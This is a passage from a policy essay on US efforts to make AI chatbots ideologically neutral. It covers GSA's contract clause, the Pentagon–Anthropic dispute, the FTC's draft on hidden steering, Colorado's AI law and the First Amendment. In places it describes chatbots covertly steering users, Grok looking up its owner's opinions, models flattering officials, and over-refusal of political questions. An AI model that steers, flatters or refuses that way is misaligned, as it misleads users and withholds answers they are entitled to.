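Palantir did not get the withdrawal it asked for. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must now use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The June draft required only "due diligence".

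GSA says it used the comments to clarify obligations and improve "commercial workability". The request for public test methods seems to have had less effect. The government keeps its right to run assessments and can still include any factor it chooses.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She says in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. An agency can still request documents and testing methods connected with the principles, even though the clause no longer says what the principles are.

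Corynne McSherry of the EFF objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean very different things to different people. The word "unsolicited" narrows it somewhat. If an official asks for a vaccination schedule and the chatbot adds its opinion of the health secretary, most people would agree that the opinion was unsolicited and ideological. It's harder to judge the reply if an official asks for average wages by race and the chatbot adds a sentence on discrimination as a possible cause. One tester could call that sentence ideological, while another could consider the answer incomplete without it.

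Quinn Anex-Ries of the CDT thinks officials could still use the accuracy duty to coerce vendors, but sees less room for political abuse than in the drafts. He is probably right about the duty. However, the government's right to suspend a system has become broader. In June it could suspend a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that there had to be an issue. Now it can do so at any time. A vendor that has made reasonable efforts can defend itself against a claim of breach, but an official who dislikes its chatbot's answers can still suspend the chatbot.

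### Reporting weaker guardrails

GSA kept one duty that favours caution throughout the process. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that increases bias, reduces "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes the answers less truthful. The March draft had a very similar rule alongside the ban on refusals, so a vendor that turned off a filter to comply with the ban might have had to report that it had weakened a guardrail.

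A vendor that makes its chatbot refuse less has to consider whether to notify the agency, but a vendor that makes it refuse more has to consider this only if the change counts as worse performance. An agency's chatbot could therefore stop answering questions about immigration without the agency receiving any notice.

GSA's seven-day notice period is also long for a change to a system prompt. In the Grok case of July 2025, notice under that rule could have arrived after the scandal. The Energy Department's clause suits such cases better because it requires notice before the change, but this stricter rule also delays urgent repairs.

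### May a vendor forbid lawful uses?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns contract restrictions rather than how a model responds to requests, but it bears directly on GSA's idea of a licence for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeal court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers while still prohibiting two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

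In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

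GSA published its first draft the same day. The draft's heading is dated February, so the removal order cannot have prompted it, but both agencies were pursuing the same aim. GSA's clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, so Anthropic could not have sold Claude under it while enforcing either prohibition.

Even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's term, Claude might still have refused to help with surveillance that the contract permitted, if it was trained to avoid such work. As with GSA's March draft, it would then be unclear whether a vendor that promises to allow every lawful use must also retrain its model to stop refusing.

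Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August federal district judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on the designation made under a law that protects the defence industrial base. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that she also struck down Hegseth's directive that military contractors boycott Anthropic. Lin doubted that the government's security concerns were sincere, partly because it was using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time.

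Anthropic lost its challenge to the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems was a security risk covered by the law.

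The courts were deciding what the government may do to a company that keeps such restrictions, and neither ruling requires Anthropic to drop its own. Any customer can decline a product whose terms it dislikes, and the Pentagon has a reasonable argument that it should not build military systems around a tool whose supplier can forbid lawful operations. Excluding the product from other contractors' systems is a much heavier penalty, because the vendor can lose customers who had no objection to its terms.

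*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

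The exclusion remained in place on 20 November, and the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would rehear it, because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the panel's split and Judge Lin's conflicting decision make a rehearing more plausible.

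Other agencies kept buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it. A vendor that restricts lawful uses can evidently still sell to parts of the government, at least while no common contract term forbids such restrictions.

### The Pentagon keeps the principles

On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause became mandatory, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on buying language models. It went to the armed services, the defence agencies, and commands including Special Operations and Cyber Command. GSA had removed most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles, but John Tenaglia, who oversees Pentagon contracting policy, supplied standard language to "document, solicit, and enforce" them, as Harper reports.

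Tenaglia said the Pentagon's guidance directly supports Trump's order and Vought's memo. The order also applies to GSA, so the two agencies have given vendors different wording under the same order. The Pentagon's guidance is closer to the order's text, while GSA's clause is easier to comply with, because a vendor can document its efforts at accuracy more easily than it can prove that its model is free of ideology.

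The Pentagon's templates take account of the objection that Palantir and the contractors' coalition had made to GSA. Buyers must get enough information to judge whether a model complies, but one attachment acknowledges that companies closer to the developer in the supply chain will usually have more of it. The memo also suggests that contracts define their key terms and that bidders submit their documentation as a formal part of the proposal. A reseller could therefore have to give the Army evidence of a model's ideological neutrality before winning a contract, while a civilian agency using GSA's clause might ask for similar documents only later, or never.

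## July 2026 onward: consumer law, free speech, and the case for and against a legal duty of neutrality

GSA's clause and the Pentagon's templates apply only to companies that want federal contracts, while consumer law applies to any company that sells to the public. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed using Section 5, the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, against AI companies that secretly steer their systems towards ideological goals. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and gave the public until 31 July to comment.

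### How advertising could create a duty

The FTC argues that AI companies have told customers "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows, and that customers have come to expect this. A company is therefore probably deceiving its users if it secretly steers its system towards a goal they did not choose and would not expect. Under the FTC's argument, the company's motive is irrelevant, so it cannot excuse the steering by saying that a state's law required it.

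PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the advertising the FTC relies on, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The evidence that anyone has broken these promises is much weaker. According to *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. One hypothetical is a company that trains its model "surreptitiously" to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions.

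Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC's central factual claim rests on a single Fox News story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. His criticism carries some weight because he directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and supports parts of the proposal. Grok would have been a better example. In July 2025 it searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, which is hard to reconcile with calling it truth-seeking.

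The FTC's draft policy would not treat every wrong answer as deception. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists exceptions for errors that come from the limits of the technology, for blocking illegal content and for preventing cyberattacks. The FTC also accepts that a model has to balance several goals, such as brevity and clarity, and that the line around bias may be "difficult to draw". It says only that a model forced to put one ideological goal "over all else" is on the wrong side of that line. Hardly any real product fits that description. A far more typical chatbot is accurate about nearly everything but evasive about a few contested subjects, and the draft gives its developer little guidance.

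The proposal began as a response to state law. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that he singled out Colorado's AI law as one that could force models "to produce false results". According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), he set a deadline of 90 days, and the FTC took 202. This history helps explain why so much of a document about hidden ideology in chatbots concerns a Colorado law on hiring, lending and similar decisions.

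The FTC does not appear to have finalised the statement by early December 2026. Even a final version would only announce how the agency reads Section 5. The FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a court, and judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law in 2024. Sayyed adds that a binding rule for the whole industry would need a much slower procedure, with hearings and a developed body of evidence. But a company that fears an investigation may change its chatbot long before any court rules.

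### One answer about rent control

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "accurate and unbiased", and a tenant whose city is about to vote on rent control asks it whether the policy reduces the number of rental homes. Suppose also that most good studies find that it does. The chatbot mentions only the benefits to existing tenants, because the company told its raters to mark down answers that might hurt the campaign for rent control.

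Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about the product. The FTC must weigh the harm against any benefits before it calls a practice unfair, but it does not have to do so before it calls one deceptive.

The FTC has a good case on the misleading claim, because "unbiased" is an express promise and the instruction to the raters makes it false. The result would be different if the company had advertised only "Meet your thinking partner", a line the FTC quotes from real marketing, because the agency would then have to show that the slogan implies a promise of neutrality. Under its own policy, the FTC can find an implied claim from the advertisement alone when the meaning is clear, but otherwise it needs evidence such as customer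 surveys. Sayyed classes such slogans as puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary customers do not take seriously.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) would reject the case even with the word "unbiased". In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, they argue that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without deciding what is objective. That is usually true, but here the instruction to the raters would prove the slant, so the FTC would not have to decide which view of rent control is objective.

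Whether reasonable customers expect neutrality is less certain. The FTC's main evidence is that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues trace this figure to an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. Some of the others may have been too busy to check, or may have checked elsewhere. Trust in an answer is also weak evidence of what a person believes about the model's training. The FTC would do well to commission a survey that asks customers directly whether they expect neutrality.

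Materiality again depends on the wording. The FTC presumes that an express claim matters to customers, because a company is unlikely to advertise something they don't care about. For some implied claims, its policy calls for "special caution". The agency might then need evidence that tenants would have used another chatbot, or relied less on this one, if they had known about the instruction.

The FTC would therefore probably win if its evidence included the word "unbiased" and the raters' instructions, but it would probably lose with only the slogan and the answer. A single slanted answer could come from the training text or from chance, and the FTC's theory covers only deliberate steering. The agency has to show that somebody steered the model, but the company's reasons are irrelevant.

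The draft's treatment of refusals is less clear. The FTC worries that companies will "surreptitiously avoid politically inflammatory outputs", so a deliberately vague answer to a tenant's question about rent control could count as deceptive. A plain refusal carries less legal risk, because the tenant can see that the chatbot has not answered. The draft exempts refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect, but many safety refusals concern material that is legal to publish.

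Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her goal just as an undisclosed "equity" goal does, and that the FTC needs evidence that customers expect safety refusals but not equity goals. Most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse help with a nerve agent, but it is less obvious that they expect it to refuse a novelist's question about poisons. Sayyed proposes settling this with a statement that safety training, and refusals that follow a disclosed policy, do not violate Section 5. Without it, a company could face an inquiry over a refusal that protects its users.

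### The way out through disclosure

The company in the example could keep its slant if it told users about it. The FTC would want more than a line in the terms of service or a one-time notice that later advertising contradicts. The further a product departs from what customers expect, the more prominent the notice has to be.

This standard is stricter than the one in Trump's order on federal purchases, under which a developer can defend a deliberate judgment if users can readily find out about it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public, but few customers read them, so publication might satisfy a federal buyer but not the FTC.

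The wording of a notice matters as much as its size. The FTC wants companies to dispel the idea that the system gives "the best answer possible". Szóka and colleagues object that developers make these choices because they think the choices improve the answers, so the notice would force companies to disparage their own products. The Supreme Court lets the government require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product, but in 2018 it rejected compelled statements about abortion.

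Sayyed proposes a sensible compromise in which companies describe their goals accurately and in their own words. For example, a company could say "We train this model not to guess a person's ethnicity from a photograph", which is a fact anyone can check, rather than "We put ideology ahead of accuracy", which is an opponent's opinion of the same policy.

Disclosure also has practical limits. Arnold & Porter finds it unclear whether a general notice that answers comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough. A model balances many goals, and users would soon stop reading if they saw a notice about each one.

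### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's original AI law required developers of "high-risk" systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It covered decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans, and did not require political neutrality.

The FTC is concerned that developers may quietly alter accurate outputs to protect themselves from liability, since a developer can be responsible when a customer's use of its system leads to discriminatory outcomes, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026). The theory could extend to ordinary chatbots. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that, in the FTC's view, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular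 groups may also break the law.

The FTC's theory assumes that removing bias makes a system less accurate, which the National Consumer Law Center disputes in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. Either side can be right, depending on the system. If a firm's managers used to underrate women, a hiring system that learned from their ratings will underrate women too, and correcting it will make it better at finding good workers, contrary to the FTC's theory. But the theory holds if a lending system already predicts repayment correctly for every group and its developer raises some groups' scores to equalise approvals, because the scores become less accurate.

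The FTC also claims that Section 5 overrides Colorado's law wherever the two conflict. Sayyed thinks there is no conflict on the FTC's own reasoning, because a company can adjust its system as Colorado requires and tell customers that it has done so. Arnold & Porter sets out a possible reply. A state law can be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even when a company can obey both, and Colorado's law may tempt companies to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. This reply is weak because, if the problem is that companies hide their changes, the FTC can already punish them for that without overriding Colorado's law.

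Civil rights and privacy groups reject both the premise and the legal theory. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the draft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argues that obeying state AI laws is less likely to be deceptive than much of the conduct those laws restrict.

Colorado's law was already being challenged in court when the FTC published its draft. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its claims, as listed in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), are that the law violates free speech, burdens interstate commerce, is too vague and denies equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, which the National Law Review describes as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's December order. On 27 April, after xAI and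 the state agreed to a pause, a magistrate judge temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law.

Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which was enacted on 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the new version removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged, so some or all of xAI's claims may be moot. The FTC says the new version still poses "many of the same concerns". PPC Land reports that the April order also covers amending legislation. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October, with a hearing on the attorney general's proposed rules due on 26 October. No court appears to have ruled on xAI's constitutional claims or on whether Section 5 overrides Colorado's law.

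xAI argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects. If a court agreed, Colorado would lose, but the FTC would also find it harder to penalise any company for the slant of its model. According to PPC Land, the Justice Department's complaint relies on equal protection.

### What the First Amendment allows

The nearest Supreme Court precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could moderate posts because it thought their feeds were skewed against conservatives. The majority wrote that it is not the government's job to correct the balance of private speech or to "un-bias" it. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without a final ruling on the Texas law, but the majority's reasoning would count heavily against a statute requiring every chatbot to be politically balanced.

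It would do so only if a developer's choices about a chatbot's answers count as speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. The platforms in *Moody* arranged posts that people had written, under rules that people had set. A language model composes a new reply that no employee has read. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to a language model. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

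The First Amendment seems most likely to protect a chatbot's answer when the company chose the message. A developer that writes a rule that its model should call slavery wrong, and trains the model until it does, has made a decision about content, much as an editor would. A political lean that the model picked up by accident from its training text looks less like anyone's message. Users also have a right to receive information, so a law could violate the First Amendment even if developers had no speech rights in a particular answer. The ACLU (2026) told the FTC that some uses of AI are protected speech and others are not. Courts will probably have to decide case by case which uses are protected.

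The FTC can answer that it is policing advertisements, and that the First Amendment does not protect commercial fraud. That answer stops working when the agency cannot judge an advertisement without judging the speech it promotes. In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined for that reason to investigate whether the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive.

Szóka and colleagues describe a later case, a 2020 ruling on a book about diabetes. Its publisher had advertised that the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of it concerned diet. The federal court treated that claim as a misrepresentation but would not rule on the book's medical theories. By the same reasoning, the FTC could pursue a chatbot company that falsely said it gave its raters no political instructions, but could not pursue one because officials thought its chatbot's answers on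 abortion were unfair.

What the First Amendment permits also depends on how the government acts:

| What the government does | Example | It may | It may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | GSA's clause | Set terms for the model it pays for | Use the contract to control what the vendor says elsewhere |
| Regulates | An FTC lawsuit | Punish false claims about a product | Rebalance private speech |
| Applies informal pressure | Missouri's letters | Criticise a chatbot and try to persuade its maker | Threaten a penalty in order to change its answers |

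Court cases about public funding limit what the government can require when it buys chatbots. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let the government forbid family planning projects it funded from counselling patients on abortion. In 2013 it struck down a rule that American groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule also governed what they said outside the programme. An agency may therefore ask for a neutral chatbot for its own staff, but it would have trouble defending a demand that the vendor make its chatbots neutral for all customers. The distinction is less clear if a vendor cannot afford a separate model for the government and changes the public one as well.

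Under *NRA v. Vullo*, an official may argue against speech but may not threaten a company with legal consequences to suppress it. Missouri's letters about Trump's ranking came close to such a threat. The FTC's draft names no target and proposes only to enforce an existing law, so a company would struggle to win a coercion case over it. The company would have a stronger case if an official phoned to complain about its chatbot and mentioned the draft.

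### The European Union's approach

The European Union does not require chatbots to be politically neutral. Its AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot with a mild slant would usually fall outside both provisions. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks to society. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

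Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and submit to independent audits. These duties most clearly cover a chatbot that is part of a large platform, as Grok is of X, or that works as a search engine.

Both laws focus on a system's effects, so a company can comply without matching left against right. But neither law precisely defines what damages public debate, so officials in Brussels also have room to push companies towards caution. Republicans in Congress complain about this, and a European could fairly make the same complaint about the FTC's use of "accuracy".

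### The case for a duty

Whether a duty of neutrality is good policy is a separate question from whether it is constitutional. The most familiar argument for the duty is that a few companies' models answer questions for a very large number of people, so one decision about training can slant more political conversations than any newspaper editor could. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) adds that the integrity of AI is a consumer protection issue because people rely on it for financial, legal and medical guidance.

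Scale matters more if chatbots can change people's minds, and the evidence that they can is strong. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more convincing than a change in survey answers because people actually gave money.

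Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

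If a third of voters used a chatbot that shifted their support for a ballot measure by 1 point, the overall result would move by a third of a point, enough to decide only a very close vote. Years of steering on many subjects might have a larger effect, and this eight-week experiment on one policy can't rule that out. But the FTC's proposal targets hidden steering, which had little effect in the experiment, and doesn't restrict open persuasion, which had a large effect.

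Hidden steering can still do harm. A tenant who decides whether to sign a lease based on a slanted answer about rents can lose money even if her politics don't change. Consumer law exists to address such losses, and they give the FTC a better reason to act than the fear of mass persuasion does.

Defenders of a duty also argue that users cannot see when a chatbot is steering them. Szóka and colleagues reply that users are not locked into one chatbot and can put the same question to several and judge for themselves. Different companies' chatbots do give different answers, as the Washington Post's test showed. But comparison helps only people who already suspect a problem, and they cannot tell from it whether a difference is deliberate. Comparison also won't reveal a lean that every model has learned from similar text.

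Finally, the government, like any customer, may choose what to buy. An agency that wants balanced summaries for its staff can ask for them. That freedom justifies purchasing terms, but not a broader legal duty of neutrality.

These arguments support a duty of openness more strongly than a duty of balance. If the problem is that users cannot see a chatbot steering them, the company can fix it by telling them, and a chatbot with a declared slant is no more deceptive than a magazine with one. Only the argument from scale clearly supports a duty of balance, and it would be weaker in a market with more variety.

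### The case against, and the replies

Critics on both the left and right object that officials would decide what counts as bias. Sayyed notes that the FTC's examples all show bias in one direction, towards "equity" and "left-wing ideology". When the FTC (2026) announced the draft, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he wanted a final policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, which is an odd aim for a consumer protection rule. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose making the FTC an arbiter of accuracy.

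A defender can reply that officials judge contested claims all the time. The FTC decides whether a pill works, and courts check its decisions. Sayyed would write the rule neutrally and limit it to what investigators can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources its maker named. A company would then break the rule if it advertised its model's answers as independent while the model looked up the owner's opinions, whatever the owner's politics. The reply works well for claims like these but not for a duty of balance, because no laboratory test can establish how much space an answer should give to opponents of abortion.

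Vague rules also leave developers unsure which answers an official will call biased. They may take an easy way to protect themselves, either by having the model refuse, as Google had Gemini do with election questions in India, or by training it to say what current officials like to hear. The second is worse for users, because they can't tell a flattering answer from any other.

American broadcasting offers a precedent in the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. In June 1987 President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the doctrine into law, saying that bureaucratic regulation could not correct a timid or biased press. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine that August, having concluded that it made stations avoid controversy, though much of the evidence came from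 broadcasters who wanted it repealed. The Supreme Court had upheld the doctrine in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce, a reason that does not apply to chatbots.

To address the worry about silence, a regulator could count refusals as failures. China's standard does this for its must-answer questions, and the FTC's draft treats quietly avoiding political subjects as possibly deceptive. But penalising refusals doesn't prevent flattery and may encourage it, because the chatbot then has to give some answer. A published test with matched requests from both sides would give companies a clearer target and make flattery easier to detect, though developers could learn to pass it.

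Critics also object that a balanced answer can misstate facts. Limiting the duty to disputes over values would help, but officials would then have to decide which disputes qualify. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC's preferred word, "accuracy", misdescribes how developers build these systems. Many requests have no accurate answer for a developer to suppress. The FTC itself cites people's use of Claude for advice on relationships and spirituality, where sensible replies can differ completely.

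The last objection should trouble the proposal's supporters most. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could use the same theory for the opposite purpose. A future FTC could say that customers expect accuracy, that a chatbot that voices doubts about climate science is pursuing a hidden agenda, and that any state law protecting such a chatbot conflicts with Section 5. It would need to change little in the draft besides the examples. Developers would have to retrain their models for each new set of officials. Even under a single president, GSA went through three versions of its neutrality terms between March and September 2026.

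Any regulation can be reversed, but Congress could make a definition of neutrality more durable by writing it into a statute. *Moody* would then be an obstacle, because a statute dictating how private companies balance their answers would do openly what Texas tried to do. A requirement to publish facts, such as a developer's instructions to its raters and its refusal rates for each side, would survive a change of president more easily because it doesn't depend on an official definition of bias. Democrats and Republicans could both use the figures, though they would almost certainly interpret them differently.
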